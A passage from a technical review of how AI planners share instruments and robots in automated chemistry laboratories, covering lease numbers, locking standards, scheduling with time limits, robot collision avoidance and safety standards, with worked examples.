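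3. At 14:10 lease 7 expires.
4. At 14:11 planner B receives lease 8, and the centrifuge's driver records the new number.
5. At 14:14 planner B's vials are in the rotor with the lid closed, ready to spin. The network recovers, and planner A's "open lid" arrives with the number 7. The driver refuses it, because 7 is lower than 8.

Without the number, the driver would accept the command as an ordinary one for a stationary centrifuge. The latch would not block it either, since the rotor is not turning yet. The lid would open and planner B's spin would fail. A delayed "spin at 4,000 rpm" command could be worse, because it might break campaign B's thin-walled vials.

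The driver has to compare the lease numbers itself. If only the coordinator did, a command delayed on its way to the driver would still get through after its lease had ended. The driver must also keep the latest number when it restarts, or it might accept a command from lease 7 again. Checking the holder's name instead would work in this example, but it would fail if planner A later got the centrifuge back under lease 9, because a delayed command from lease 7 would still carry the right name.

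The Lab Agent Protocol (LAP) combines leases with grant numbers. In *LAP*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues published version 0.1 in June 2026 as a proposed standard for communication between AI agents and instruments. They say it has no implementation yet, so its rules are untested. An agent requests an instrument, and a particular sample if necessary, for a fixed period. It can also set a maximum cost for everything it does under the lease. In LAP, the grant number is called an "epoch", and an instrument rejects work submitted under an old one. A hazardous step requires a person's signed approval as well as a lease. An emergency stop works regardless of who holds the lease.

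LAP has two kinds of lease. An exclusive lease gives one agent the sole right to submit work that changes an instrument's state. A shared-read lease lets several agents read the instrument's status and data at once. If an agent requests an instrument that another agent holds, it gets a conflict error with the holder's identity and the time the lease expires, so it can queue or try again later.

As specified, this scheme has two weaknesses. First, an exclusive lease and a shared-read lease cannot be active at the same time, so planner B could not get a lease to read the block's temperature while planner A heats it. A monitoring program that kept renewing its shared-read lease could also keep planner A off the block indefinitely. Second, an agent that receives a conflict error does not get a place in a queue. Unless the laboratory has a coordinator, the instrument goes to whichever agent asks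 first after the lease ends. Under LAP, a coordinator may set fair quotas or interrupt a less urgent job, and is expected to check for hazards across instruments.

Instruments that use SiLA 2, an open standard for connecting laboratory instruments, can offer an optional locking feature called LockController. SiLA's *WIP* (2021), a proposed example for the standard's Python software, demonstrates the feature more than four years before LAP appeared. The example uses client metadata, information that a program attaches to its commands, presumably so that the instrument can recognize the lock's holder. Zhu and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they argue that LAP fills a gap because SiLA 2 has no concept of exclusive reservation, though they may have meant that the standard doesn't make reservation compulsory. A laboratory that wants to rely on LockController should check whether each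 instrument offers it, whether its locks expire, and what happens to a running command when they do.

### Before the next agent takes over

Handing over the centrifuge at 14:11 was easy because it was empty. Suppose instead that planner A loses its connection just after starting a ten-minute spin, and its lease expires six minutes later with the rotor still turning and campaign A's vials inside. The grant number will block planner A's late commands, but it won't stop the rotor or take out the vials. If the coordinator gives the centrifuge to planner B at this point, planner B can't use it until the rotor stops and the vials are removed.

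OPC UA, the OPC Foundation's communication standard for industrial machines, deals with part of this problem. In an older edition, a lock ends after a set period of inactivity, but this does not cancel a command already running. In a newer edition, the inactivity timer starts only after the lock holder's last activity has finished. That helps if the command to spin counts as active until the rotor stops. But if the driver starts the rotor by writing a value, the write finishes in a fraction of a second, and the timer may then run while the rotor is still turning.

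A lock can also last too long. According to the OPC Foundation, a lock renews automatically while its holder subscribes to the device's data. A planner that had stopped making decisions but still received speed readings could therefore keep the centrifuge locked all night.

A coordinator can handle this by adding a state between "reserved" and "free". When planner A's lease expires, the centrifuge becomes unavailable to both planners. The coordinator lets the spin finish, because stopping it early would leave solids in campaign A's samples. Before it makes the centrifuge available again, it should confirm that:

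- the rotor has stopped;
- every place in the rotor is empty, according to a camera or another independent check;
- campaign A's vials are in known positions in the rack;
- the arm is clear of the lid and has nothing in its gripper;
- no script from planner A is still sending commands.

If any of these checks fails, the centrifuge stays unavailable and the coordinator calls a person. The existing systems and designs require much less.

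| System | What frees the instrument | What it confirms first |
|---|---|---|
| NIST platform, McDannald and colleagues | The arm finishes moving the vial out. | The move has finished. The paper describes no separate check that the place is empty. |
| AlabOS, Fei and colleagues | The task ends, whether it succeeds or fails. | Nothing more at that moment. After an error that the software cannot handle, it notifies the operators. |
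| HELAO-async, Guevarra and colleagues | The device's server finishes the action and turns to the next request. | Whatever the laboratory has programmed that server to check. |
| OPC UA, OPC Foundation | The holder is inactive for a set period. | In the newer edition, the holder's last activity has finished. |
| LAP, Zhu and colleagues | The holder releases the lease or fails to renew it, or a coordinator interrupts the job. | No requirement that the machine has stopped or the sample has left. |

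The NIST rule is the closest to what a shared centrifuge needs, because it ties release to moving the sample. But it works only if the arm's program finishes correctly. If a vial slips from the gripper and the arm still reports success, as in the earlier reactor block example, the software will free a place that is still occupied.

AlabOS releases devices after failures so that a broken task cannot hold them forever. About 4% of the A-Lab's heating tasks ended in an error that the software could not recover from. If a heating task fails with eight samples in the furnace, it loses its reservation while the samples are still inside. The sample records should still list those positions as full, which should keep new tasks out of them, but only if the records are correct. Fei and colleagues rely on operators to remove the affected samples and reset the device. A laboratory that runs overnight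 would be safer if it kept the furnace reserved until someone had done this.

LAP tracks samples as they move between instruments, and a task waits until the receiving instrument confirms that its sample has arrived. LAP's list of errors includes a missing sample but not a previous user's sample left in place, which is what planner B would find in the centrifuge.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a platform where a technician makes the final check. Before a campaign, the technician compares the requested layout of vials with the contents of the machine and edits the table until the two match. If the technician cancels the session or it times out, the software changes nothing and returns the robot to its previous state. This works well if the technician hasn't touched anything, but if she has already swapped three vials when the session times out, the software restores a table that no longer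 matches the machine. After a timeout, the coordinator should therefore keep the machine unavailable until somebody has checked the vials again.

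## Scheduling work that cannot wait

The coordinator can protect the vials in the centrifuge by keeping it locked until somebody has checked it, but campaign B's vials may spoil in the queue. A lock doesn't ensure that an instrument will be free in time. Some samples decay or dry out while they wait, and a mixture left in a hot block keeps reacting and may overheat. Before the chemistry starts, the coordinator therefore has to work out how long each sample will wait between steps.

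Waiting already restricts what some laboratories can attempt. *Optimization of robotic liquid handling as a capacitated vehicle routing problem* describes a self-driving platform that blends polymers to protect an enzyme from heat. Blends with more components took longer to pipette, often longer than reagents such as the enzyme would keep. This was a key reason the team limited each blend to four components.

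### Minimum and maximum delays

Laboratory schedulers usually start from the job shop problem, which comes from manufacturing. Each job is a series of steps in a fixed order. Each step has a known duration and needs a particular machine, which can do only one step at a time. The usual aim is to finish the last job as early as possible.

Lab Scheduler's *problem definition* adapts this to robotic laboratories. It adds how many samples a machine can hold, how many it needs before it can run, and whether a robot can load it during a run. It also sets two limits on the gap between linked steps:

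minimum delay ≤ start of next step − end of previous step ≤ maximum delay

The minimum delay allows for things like transport and cooling, and the maximum keeps a sample from waiting too long. Sometimes the two are almost equal. *An optimization case study for solving a transport robot scheduling problem* describes a BASF laboratory where each sample must be photographed immediately after shaking and again at set intervals.

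When there is a maximum delay between steps, starting a step as soon as its machine is free can be a mistake. Zhou's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Genetic Algorithm and Simulated Annealing for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling Problem* (2025), explains that if one step happens too early, the gap before the next may exceed the limit. If transport alone takes longer than the maximum delay, there may be no valid schedule, however long the jobs are allowed to take.

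Itoh et al. (2021), in *Optimal Scheduling for Laboratory Automation of Life Science Experiments with Time Constraints*, allow a time limit to run from the start or end of one step to the start or end of another. For example, a limit between the starts of two steps keeps parallel treatments synchronized. Itoh et al. warn that optimizing for throughput alone could produce "faster but poorer results". In one simulation, they scheduled three jobs that prepare samples for DNA sequencing, with 10-minute limits around the enzyme steps. The jobs could still overlap under these limits, and took 576 minutes when scheduled together, compared with 756 one after another.

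### Working backwards from the LC-MS

Suppose campaign A's LC-MS run lasts from 9:00 to 9:25. Campaign B has a 40-minute reaction that ends with quenching, which stops the chemistry, for example by adding a cold solvent. The LC-MS must inject the product within 10 minutes of quenching, and those 10 minutes include transport. The coordinator works backwards:

1. The LC-MS becomes free at 9:25, so the injection cannot happen earlier.
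2. Quenching can happen no earlier than 9:15.
3. Heating can start no earlier than 8:35.

If the block were free at 8:20 and planner B started immediately, the product would be ready at 9:00 and then wait 25 minutes. This would happen even if both campaigns held all the right locks.

Starting the heating at 8:35, the earliest valid time, leaves no margin for delay. The 10 minutes run out at exactly 9:25, so a one-minute overrun by campaign A spoils the sample. Suppose the mobile robot needs four minutes to deliver the vial. If heating starts at 8:41 instead, quenching happens at 9:21 and the vial arrives at 9:25, six minutes before the limit, and the LC-MS loses no time. A later start would protect the sample against a longer overrun, but the LC-MS would stand idle if campaign A finished on time.

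The coordinator chooses 8:41. At 9:12 the LC-MS pump pressure becomes unsteady, and planner A asks to repeat its run from 9:25 to 9:50. Campaign B's vial has been heating for half an hour, and each of its options has a drawback:

- **Go first.** The LC-MS injects campaign B's vial at 9:25 and repeats campaign A's run afterwards. This works only if campaign A's sample can wait and the pump has recovered.
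- **Heat for longer.** For an injection at 9:50, quenching must wait until at least 9:40. The reaction then lasts 59 minutes or more, so the result no longer describes a 40-minute reaction. The extra heating may also be unsafe.
- **Quench on time and wait.** The product waits 29 minutes. The LC-MS will still produce a normal-looking trace, which could mislead planner B unless the coordinator marks the sample as late.
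- **Store the product cold.** This saves the sample if the product is stable in the cold and the laboratory has prepared a place for it.
- **Discard the sample and start again.** This costs reagents and another 40 minutes in the block.

Going first is probably the best choice if the pump is working again. If it isn't, campaign B needs a hold point, a step at which an experiment can wait without danger or loss.

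### Planning a hold point before heating

Campaign B has a hold point before heating, as long as its ingredients don't react at room temperature. It has none during heating, because the reaction continues while the vial cools after the heater switches off. Switching off the heater would also disturb every other vial in the block.

There may be another hold point after quenching if the product keeps at 4 °C, perhaps for twelve hours. But someone must first confirm that with stored samples, the cold rack must have a free place, and the mobile robot must be able to reach the rack before the product decays. Nobody can arrange all this in the nine minutes between the pump fault and quenching, so the coordinator should not start heating until it has reserved both the LC-MS slot and a place in the cold rack.

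If the product degrades while it waits, the researchers can leave a generous gap before the LC-MS slot and accept that they will sometimes lose a sample. If the mixture could also overheat or build up pressure, they need to arrange a safe place for it before the reaction starts, whether or not anyone will still want the result.

The NIST platform in effect has a hold point before mixing. McDannald and colleagues require each reaction to start within four minutes of dispensing the ingredients, so the platform doesn't dispense anything until the heater block is hot. An empty vial can wait for hours if an earlier batch is still using the block. The paper describes no procedure for a filled vial that misses the four-minute limit because the arm has failed.

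The droplet reactors in *Parallel multi-droplet platform for reaction kinetics and optimization* pose a similar problem. Preparing droplets back to back can leave two of them needing the same hardware at once, unless the reactions are long compared with the other steps. So before preparing a droplet, the software checks the upcoming demand on the liquid handler, the reactors and the liquid chromatograph.

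### Fixed schedules, rescheduling and priority rules

A coordinator can calculate every start time in advance, recalculate when something changes, or apply a simple rule whenever an instrument becomes free.

| Method | Throughput | Predictability | After a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | High while steps take as long as expected | High until the first serious delay | Later steps keep their old times, so samples may wait too long. |
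| Rescheduling after each event | High if the calculation is fast | Moderate, because planned times move | The coordinator can protect samples already in progress if a valid schedule remains. |
| Priority rule | Often lower, because the rule doesn't look ahead | Low, because finishing times depend on what else arrives | Work continues at once, but a new reaction may finish with no instrument free to measure it. |

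Priority rules are common because they are easy to write and understand. According to Itoh et al., the University of Liverpool's 2020 mobile robot started the oldest job in the queue, while another laboratory's software chose the step with the earliest prescribed time. An oldest-first rule would have put campaign B's vial in the block at 8:20. To avoid that, the coordinator would also have to check when the LC-MS would be free, which is a simple form of scheduling.

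Automata sells rescheduling software, and its article *Why Lab Scheduling Breaks* argues for rescheduling. The company claims that its software can revise a schedule in fractions of a second, even if the first calculation took dozens of minutes, because it starts from the previous solution. The article gives no measurements, but McDannald and colleagues report a similar pattern. Their software took about 28 seconds to schedule 16 samples and 1.4 seconds to revise the schedule when eight more arrived.

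Other problems take longer. Itoh et al. needed about 140 seconds of calculation to schedule three sequencing jobs together. According to Lab Scheduler's *Formulation as Constraint Program (CP)*, a reasonable solution should take no more than a minute for up to 80 steps. In the invented laboratory, two batches of eight vials with six steps each would have 96 steps. Approximate methods can save time. On the hardest set of jobs in Zhou's thesis, one cut the calculation time by more than 96% but produced a schedule 10.1% longer than the best possible. When a vial has six minutes to spare, the faster answer is worth the longer schedule. The coordinator should also not start new reactions until it has the revised schedule.

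Sometimes no valid schedule remains, because rescheduling cannot change what has already happened. For such cases, Lab Scheduler has an optional setting that lets a schedule break a limit in return for a penalty. This is reasonable for a sample that gets slightly worse with each minute, but dangerous for a limit that prevents overheating, because saving enough time elsewhere could outweigh the penalty. The coordinator should never trade away a safety limit. If it can't meet one, it should move the material to its prepared safe place and call a person.

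Repeats also need a limit, because if campaign A's second run failed too, a third would delay everyone again. The platform in *La Agente Óptima* restarts a campaign automatically after most unexpected faults, but alerts a person if the same fault occurs twice in a row. It runs only one campaign at a time, which avoids conflicts between campaigns but leaves instruments idle.

A coordinator can also fix the order of the steps without fixing their clock times. *Proactive and Reactive Constraint Programming for Stochastic Project Scheduling with Maximal Time-Lags* (van den Houten, Planken and colleagues, 2024) compared a plan made entirely in advance, rescheduling during the work, and a flexible schedule that sets only part of the order, all with uncertain durations and maximum delays. The flexible schedule gave the best solutions and was relatively quick to calculate. The study covers project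 scheduling in general, but the NIST software works in a similar way. It takes the order of samples from the schedule and starts most steps once the previous ones have finished.

### Four experiments, three robots and 18 stations

Zhou, Luo and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China tested shared scheduling on physical equipment in *A multi-robot–multi-task scheduling system for autonomous chemistry laboratories* (*Digital Discovery*, 2025). They ran four unrelated experiments, with 36 samples in total, using two mobile robots, one benchtop robot and 18 automated stations. Three of the experiments made or tested catalysts, and the fourth measured how a dye glows in different solvent mixtures.

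The team ran the full set twice. When the robots finished each experiment before starting the next, the work took 4,348 minutes, about three days. When the software scheduled all four together, it took 2,580 minutes, about 41% less (the paper says "nearly 40%"). The comparison is fair in that the software had already overlapped the samples within each experiment in the slower run. But the team tested each arrangement only once.

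Much of the saving seems to come from overlapping long steps, such as 10 hours of baking in one experiment and 12 hours of stirring in another. The second mobile robot contributed little, carrying out 90 of the 854 robot operations in the combined run, while the first carried out 604.

The team also simulated the arrival of a fifth experiment 800 minutes into the work. Starting it after the others had finished would have added 748 minutes, but rescheduling all the unfinished steps added only 39. The software calculated the new schedule in two seconds.

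These results are less informative about work that cannot wait. The software's constraints cover step order, station capacity, matching conditions within a batch, and rules such as balancing the centrifuge, but none sets a maximum delay. The software could therefore leave a decaying sample on a station for hours if this didn't delay the last job. The paper also reports no tests in which something failed. When something does fail, an administrator can restart the station or resend the command.

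The software had predicted 2,912 minutes for the combined run because the team deliberately used generous estimates. Generous estimates are sensible when promising a finishing time, but they can harm a sample that can wait only a limited time between steps. If a spin scheduled for 15 minutes ends after 10 and the next step still starts at its planned time, the vial waits five extra minutes. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by following the planned order but letting the actual times vary.

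The other schedulers' tests also measure speed. Itoh et al. and Zhou's thesis include maximum delays as constraints, but compare methods by total time and calculation time. McDannald and colleagues also minimize total time. A safety test would deliberately delay an instrument, then count how many samples exceeded their time limits and how many of those became dangerous.

### Urgent and low-priority work

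Total time is a poor guide to which sample should go first. When eight new samples were added to the NIST schedule, the scheduler could place the drying steps of eight earlier samples anywhere in a window of about three and a half days without delaying the end of the schedule. It treated all those times as equally good. In practice the platform starts each drying step as soon as it can, but McDannald and colleagues leave open how to set priorities between experiments.

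Priorities bring back the risk of starvation. If campaign B's vials always go first because they decay, and planner B sends a new one to the LC-MS every 25 minutes, campaign A's stable vials could wait indefinitely. The usual remedy, raising the priority of vials as they wait, could let one of campaign A's overtake a campaign B vial with two minutes left. Giving every sample a measurement deadline would work better, perhaps 24 hours for campaign A and 10 minutes after quenching for campaign B. The coordinator can then make room for campaign A by delaying campaign B's next reaction before heating, when waiting does no harm.

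What counts as urgent depends on the laboratory. *Urgent samples in clinical laboratories* explains that hospital laboratories typically minimize turnaround time for priority samples because patients' lives depend on them, while commercial laboratories that do routine tests mainly minimize costs. In a shared research laboratory, urgency should depend on how soon a sample will spoil or become dangerous. The time limits should come from tested procedures, because otherwise a planner could get its work scheduled sooner by claiming a shorter limit.

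Even urgent work should not interrupt a step that cannot stop safely. If the coordinator cut off campaign A's LC-MS run at 9:12 to make room for campaign B, compounds left in the column could appear in campaign B's trace. On the NIST platform, opening a hot, pressurized reactor slot to make room for an urgent vial could injure someone. In a reaction that releases heat, stopping the stirrer could let unreacted ingredients build up and then react all at once when stirring restarts.

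*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes software that can pause tasks, reorder them or move them to other devices when instruments are busy or late. Reordering is fairly safe for samples already at a hold point, but pausing in the middle of a step may not be. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes that every action come with a statement of its duration, its prerequisites and how it may be cancelled. After a failure, the scheduler would use this information to retry the step, compensate for it or abort. The paper acknowledges that physical reversibility depends on the device and the operation. A coordinator that can cancel an LC-MS booking still cannot separate two reagents that have already mixed.

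## Keeping robots from colliding with one another and with people

A schedule can give the arm and the mobile robot valid times at every instrument and still let them collide on the way. The plan for campaign B's vial specifies when the mobile robot must reach the LC-MS, but not where it will be at each moment or whether the arm will be reaching across its route. Locks on instruments don't prevent these collisions either, unless there are also locks for the space between instruments.

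### Five ways to keep robots apart

In the invented laboratory, the arm leaves vials for the LC-MS on a handover rack at the end of its bench, and the mobile robot docks there to collect them. The mobile robot makes six four-minute trips an hour, each including half a minute at the rack. The table compares five rules, from the simplest to the most flexible.

| Rule | Cost in time | What the robots must sense or know |
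|---|---|---|
| One robot moves at a time | The arm stands still for 24 minutes of every hour. | Whether the other robot has really stopped |
| Fixed zones | None inside a zone, but vials need a way across the boundary. | Each robot's own position |
| Reserved zones or route segments | The arm keeps away from the rack for 3 minutes of every hour. | Each robot's own position, and whether all of it has left a segment |
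| Jointly planned paths | Little waiting if the plan is good, plus the time to calculate it | Every robot's position, and whether it is on time |
| Continuous speed control | Robots slow down only when they are close. | The other robot's distance and speed, many times a second |

Letting one robot move at a time is reasonable when reactions take hours, because the arm may have nothing to do for those 24 minutes. The rule needs a reliable sign that a robot has stopped. A reading from the wheels or joints is better evidence than a "task complete" message, because a software fault can leave a robot moving at its last commanded speed.

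Fixed zones break down at the handover rack, where the zones must overlap or no vial could change hands. A sliding tray could carry vials across the boundary, but it is one more machine that can jam. (RABIT, the bug-intervention tool mentioned earlier, has its own rules for two arms, which the next section covers.)

A reserved zone is a lock on space. While the mobile robot docks, the coordinator locks the area around the rack and the arm works elsewhere. On a long route, the robot reserves the next segment before it leaves the current one. The coordinator should free a segment only when the whole robot and its load have left it because, as with the centrifuge, a lease can expire while the space is still occupied. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can deadlock. To prevent this, the coordinator can grant a robot either the whole corridor up to the next passing place or none of it.

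### Planning every route together

Planning the robots' paths jointly avoids most of this waiting, but the best plan can be very hard to find. Adamson, Flaherty and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at the University of Liverpool, worked out how hard in *Collision-Free Robot Scheduling*. They treat the laboratory as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. A robot can stay at a point or move along a line to the next point, which takes one time step. Each task has a fixed location and duration, and one robot must stay there until the task is finished. Two robots may never occupy the same point at the same time or swap places along a line. The aim is to finish the last task as early as possible.

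Adamson and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, even for some very simple layouts. This means nobody knows a method that finds the fastest plan quickly in every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds for two or more robots in a star-shaped layout, such as dead-end bays around one central spot. On planar graphs, which are maps with no crossing lines, it holds even for a single robot. *Fast and Near-Optimal Collision-Free Robot Scheduling On Paths* (Flaherty, Spirakis and Zamaraeva, 2025) adds that the problem is also hard for one robot on a square grid, even if all its tasks take equally long.

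The difficulty comes mainly from planning routes and dividing tasks, not from avoiding collisions. A single robot has nothing to collide with, but it still has to find the shortest tour of many places. In the proof for a layout where every point connects directly to every other, the robots never need to visit the same point, and the difficulty is dividing the tasks so that all the robots finish together. Tasks of 3, 4, 5 and 6 steps split easily into two groups of 9, but with hundreds of tasks an exact split can be very hard to find.

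The result therefore limits how fast a laboratory can run, not how safe it can be. Before any robot moves, the coordinator can quickly check a planner's proposed routes by stepping through them and looking for two robots in the same place. It can do this even if it could not have found the fastest routes itself.

Corridors are much easier. If all tasks take equally long, Adamson and colleagues' method finds the fastest plan in a time roughly proportional to the number of robots × the number of tasks × the length of the corridor. They also have exact methods for a loop, and for a loop with a corridor attached. In a corridor, the method gives each robot its own stretch, so that robots never need to pass each other. The time for one robot is:

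distance to the nearer end task + distance between the two end tasks + total task time

Suppose a corridor has ten points, with robots at points 2 and 9 and tasks at points 1, 4, 6 and 10. Moving to the next point takes one step, and each task takes three. The first robot alone would need 1 + 9 steps to travel and 12 to do the tasks, or 22 in total. If it does only the tasks at 1 and 4, it needs 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 steps, while the second robot needs 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 for the other two. Any other way of dividing the corridor into two stretches takes at least 15 steps, so the coordinator chooses this one, and the robots finish in 11.

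When tasks differ in length, the same method no longer guarantees the fastest plan. Adamson and colleagues prove that its plan takes at most *k* times as long as the best one, where *k* is the number of robots, so at most twice as long for two robots. In their shorter *Brief Announcement* (2024), they conjecture that a fast exact method exists for this case too, but had not found one.

The method does far better in experiments than this guarantee suggests. Flaherty and colleagues tested it on 74,251 small cases with corridors of up to 12 points. Its plans were on average 0.4% longer than the best possible, and about 95% of them were optimal. In one case, an exact solver took more than four hours to find a 63-step plan, while this method found a 66-step plan in under a millisecond.

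A simpler rule that favours short tasks and nearby robots produced plans 16.7% longer than the best. It did much worse in longer corridors when the robots started close together, averaging 571 steps compared with 129. One robot could claim all the tasks on its side of the group and block the robots behind it.

This model leaves out some of what the invented laboratory needs. Each of its tasks happens at a single point, while the mobile robot mainly carries vials from one point to another. The model also assumes that any robot can do any task, but a real arm cannot leave its bench. Finally, it lets a robot enter a point in the same step as another robot leaves it, so if the robot in front stalls, the one behind drives into it. A laboratory could require each point to stay empty for a step before the next robot enters, but this slows all the robots down and still fails if a robot is two steps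 late.

### Limiting speed as the gap closes

Robots therefore need a rule that works when the plan has gone wrong. A control barrier function is a formula whose value is positive while the robots are safe and zero at the boundary of safety. The rule limits how fast that value may fall, and the limit tightens as the boundary gets closer. For two robots, the value can be the spare distance between them:

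closing speed ≤ rate constant × (distance − minimum distance)

Suppose the laboratory buys a second mobile robot, and the two meet head-on in a corridor. They are 1.5 m apart and must stay at least 0.5 m apart, which leaves a spare distance of 1.0 m. With a rate constant of 0.8 per second, the gap between them may close at no more than 0.8 m/s. The limit falls to 0.4 m/s when they are 1.0 m apart and to 0.08 m/s when they are 0.6 m apart. If they follow the limit exactly, the spare distance shrinks by about 55% every second and never reaches zero.

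The limit applies to the two robots' combined closing speed, which is easy to overlook when each robot runs its own software. If each robot calculates that 0.8 m/s is allowed and drives toward the other at that speed, they approach each other at 1.6 m/s. They need a shared rule that divides the limit between them, such as 0.4 m/s each.

Even the faster approach is safe in theory, because both robots keep slowing down as the gap shrinks, but real robots may not be able to brake hard enough. Suppose each robot can slow at no more than 0.5 m/s². That is enough to follow the limit from a closing speed of 0.8 m/s, which at first requires each robot to slow at 0.32 m/s², but not from 1.6 m/s, which requires 1.28 m/s².

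Delay makes this worse, because the robots keep moving while they measure, calculate and send commands. If both have to stop, the distance they use up between them is:

closing speed × delay + closing speed² ÷ (2 × combined braking)

Suppose two robots are 1.5 m apart and start braking after a 0.3-second delay, with a combined deceleration of 1.0 m/s². If they are closing at 0.8 m/s, they cover 0.24 m during the delay and 0.32 m while braking, so they stop 0.94 m apart. At 1.6 m/s they would need 0.48 + 1.28 = 1.76 m to stop, which is more than the 1.5 m between them, so they collide at about 0.7 m/s.

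Even if robots share the allowance correctly, they can stop too close together when the delay is long. With a delay of one second, robots closing at 0.8 m/s use 1.12 m and stop 0.38 m apart, which is less than the minimum distance. The laboratory should therefore measure the delay before it chooses the rate constant. It should also measure braking with a full load, because a robot carrying open vials may have to brake gently to avoid spilling them.

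Another approach builds braking into the formula. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) limits the closing speed to the square root of 2 × combined braking × spare distance. In the corridor this gives 1.41 m/s, which is higher than 0.8 m/s because the formula makes no allowance for delay. Beyond about 3.6 m, however, the simpler rule allows higher speeds than this one. These robots could not stop in time from those speeds, so the simpler rule also needs a speed cap.

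Wang and colleagues also divide the responsibility for avoiding a collision unequally, giving more freedom to manoeuvre to robots that can brake and accelerate harder. One version works even if a robot doesn't know its neighbour's limits, as long as it can measure the neighbour's relative position and speed. They tested the approach in simulation and on four wheeled research robots, conditions quite different from those in a laboratory with glassware and people.

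*Safe-SDL* proposes running barrier functions on dedicated hardware below the planning software in self-driving laboratories. The controller changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot within its safety limits. If the planned speed is 0.6 m/s and the limit is 0.4 m/s, the robot drives at 0.4 m/s. A higher rate constant in the barrier function lets a robot keep its speed for longer but may require sharper corrections later. The paper's main case studies concern overheating, contamination and high-energy processes, so they provide little evidence of how well the method keeps moving robots apart.

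A barrier function also doesn't guide the robots to their destinations. The two in the corridor would creep towards each other until the gap was almost down to 0.5 m and then stay there, so the coordinator still has to decide which one backs up.

### The fire at Ocado's warehouse

A collision between robots can do much more damage than bending a gripper. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Erith, London. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), the call came at 12:42, and around 100 firefighters with 15 fire engines had the blaze under control at 02:17. About 800 staff left the building, and no injuries were reported.

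Early reports blamed the fire on a collision between two robots, but Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado's Erith CFC* (2021) noted that the fire brigade still considered the cause unclear. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed it to a collision of three robots on the grid where they work. Ocado's explanation is credible because a company that sells its automation has little reason to blame its own robots, but it comes from the operator, not an independent investigator.

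The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the site was running again two days later. Ocado credits its fire protection, much of which followed a safety review in 2019. That year, a fire that followed an electrical fault had destroyed the company's whole Andover warehouse, according to CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service*. The Andover fire was far more destructive even though no collision was reported, which suggests that containing a fire matters at least as much as preventing a collision.

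The Ocado case shows that a collision between robots can plausibly start a serious fire, but it gives almost no evidence of how often this would happen in a laboratory. A warehouse grid packs many robots into a small area, while the invented laboratory has one or two mobile robots moving slowly across a room. But a laboratory may keep flammable solvents along the robots' route, and its mobile robots carry lithium batteries. It would be sensible to park and charge the robots away from the solvents, and to have a person inspect a robot's battery after any hard knock.

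### Standards for robots near people

A person doesn't share the speed allowance with a robot, and the robot can't count on her to brake. Somebody who walks towards a robot at 1.2 m/s from 1.5 m away already exceeds the 0.8 m/s limit on her own, so the robot can only stop or back away.

Two international standards cover most of the machines involved. One of them, ISO 10218, applies to industrial robots such as the arm. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that Part 1 of the 2025 edition is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, who turn robots into working installations. The new edition also incorporates an earlier specification for collaborative robots, which work close to people. According to the American National Standards Institute, the changes to Part 1 include a test for the maximum force a robot can exert and requirements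 for cybersecurity where it affects safety. These requirements are relevant to any laboratory whose AI planners send commands over a network.

Part 2 covers an installation from design to disposal, including how its machines fit together (ISO, 2025), so buying an arm that meets Part 1 is not enough. A research group that connects the arm to a centrifuge and a mobile robot is acting as an integrator, even if it doesn't see itself as one. ISO also appears to list acids and bases among the matters outside Part 2, so a chemistry laboratory should check the full text before relying on it.

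ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless trucks, which ISO (2023) defines to include autonomous mobile robots. ANSI explains that the brakes should work when the power fails, come on automatically if the truck loses control of its speed or steering, and be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. As in the corridor example, a scanner that detects a person at 1.5 m is not enough for a robot that needs 2 m to stop. ISO notes that the condition of the floor and aisles also significantly affects safety, and the standard specifies how to prepare them. In a laboratory, a puddle or a stool in the aisle could invalidate a braking test done on a clear, dry floor. A mobile robot with an arm on top would probably need to meet both standards.

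### People at a shared instrument

A robot that has stopped for a chemist at the LC-MS still has to decide what to do next. In the Liverpool intention study, the robot uses a camera on its base to decide. Software finds people and equipment in each image and measures the distances between them. A vision-language model then judges, yes or no, whether the person is blocking the robot and whether she is using the equipment. If both answers are yes, the robot might ask whether it should wait until she has finished.

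Veeramani and colleagues collected 3,270 sets of images and depth readings in their laboratory, with themselves as the participants. They trained the model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this process for a total of five runs. They counted an answer as correct only if both parts were right.

| Situation | Original model | After training | After training, with distances added |
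|---|---|---|---|
| Person using the equipment the robot needs | 29% | 88% | 70% |
| Person blocking the route | 20% | 94% | 94% |
| Several people in front of the robot | 43% | 90% | 82% |

Training improved the model greatly, but adding measured distances to the prompt made it worse in two of the three situations. The distances settled some ambiguous cases, but the longer prompt often confused the model or made it rely too heavily on simple distance rules. The model also tended to treat the robot's destination as straight ahead, so it missed people who blocked the way by standing beside the target equipment.

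These results may overstate the model's accuracy. The participants knew what the study was about, and it is unclear from the paper whether nearly identical frames from one recording could appear in both the training and test data. The team has not yet used the method on a robot during real experiments. An error rate of 6% to 12% is acceptable if the worst outcome is an unnecessary question or a wasted minute, but it is far too high for deciding whether to brake, so the laser scanner should still control braking.

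Chemist Eye, the camera system from the same university, also responds to emergencies. If someone isn't wearing a lab coat, it stops the mobile robots and plays a spoken warning, then alerts staff on Slack if the person still has no coat after ten minutes. If it detects a possible accident or a temperature above a set limit (55 °C in the tests), it gives a vision-language model a map and prompts the model to choose where each robot should go.

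In the 2025 version of the paper, the better of two models, given the best set of questions, recognized lab coats in 97.5% of images and possible accidents in 97%. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues ran these tests in simulation, using recordings from their laboratory. The 88% figure given earlier comes from the 2026 version.

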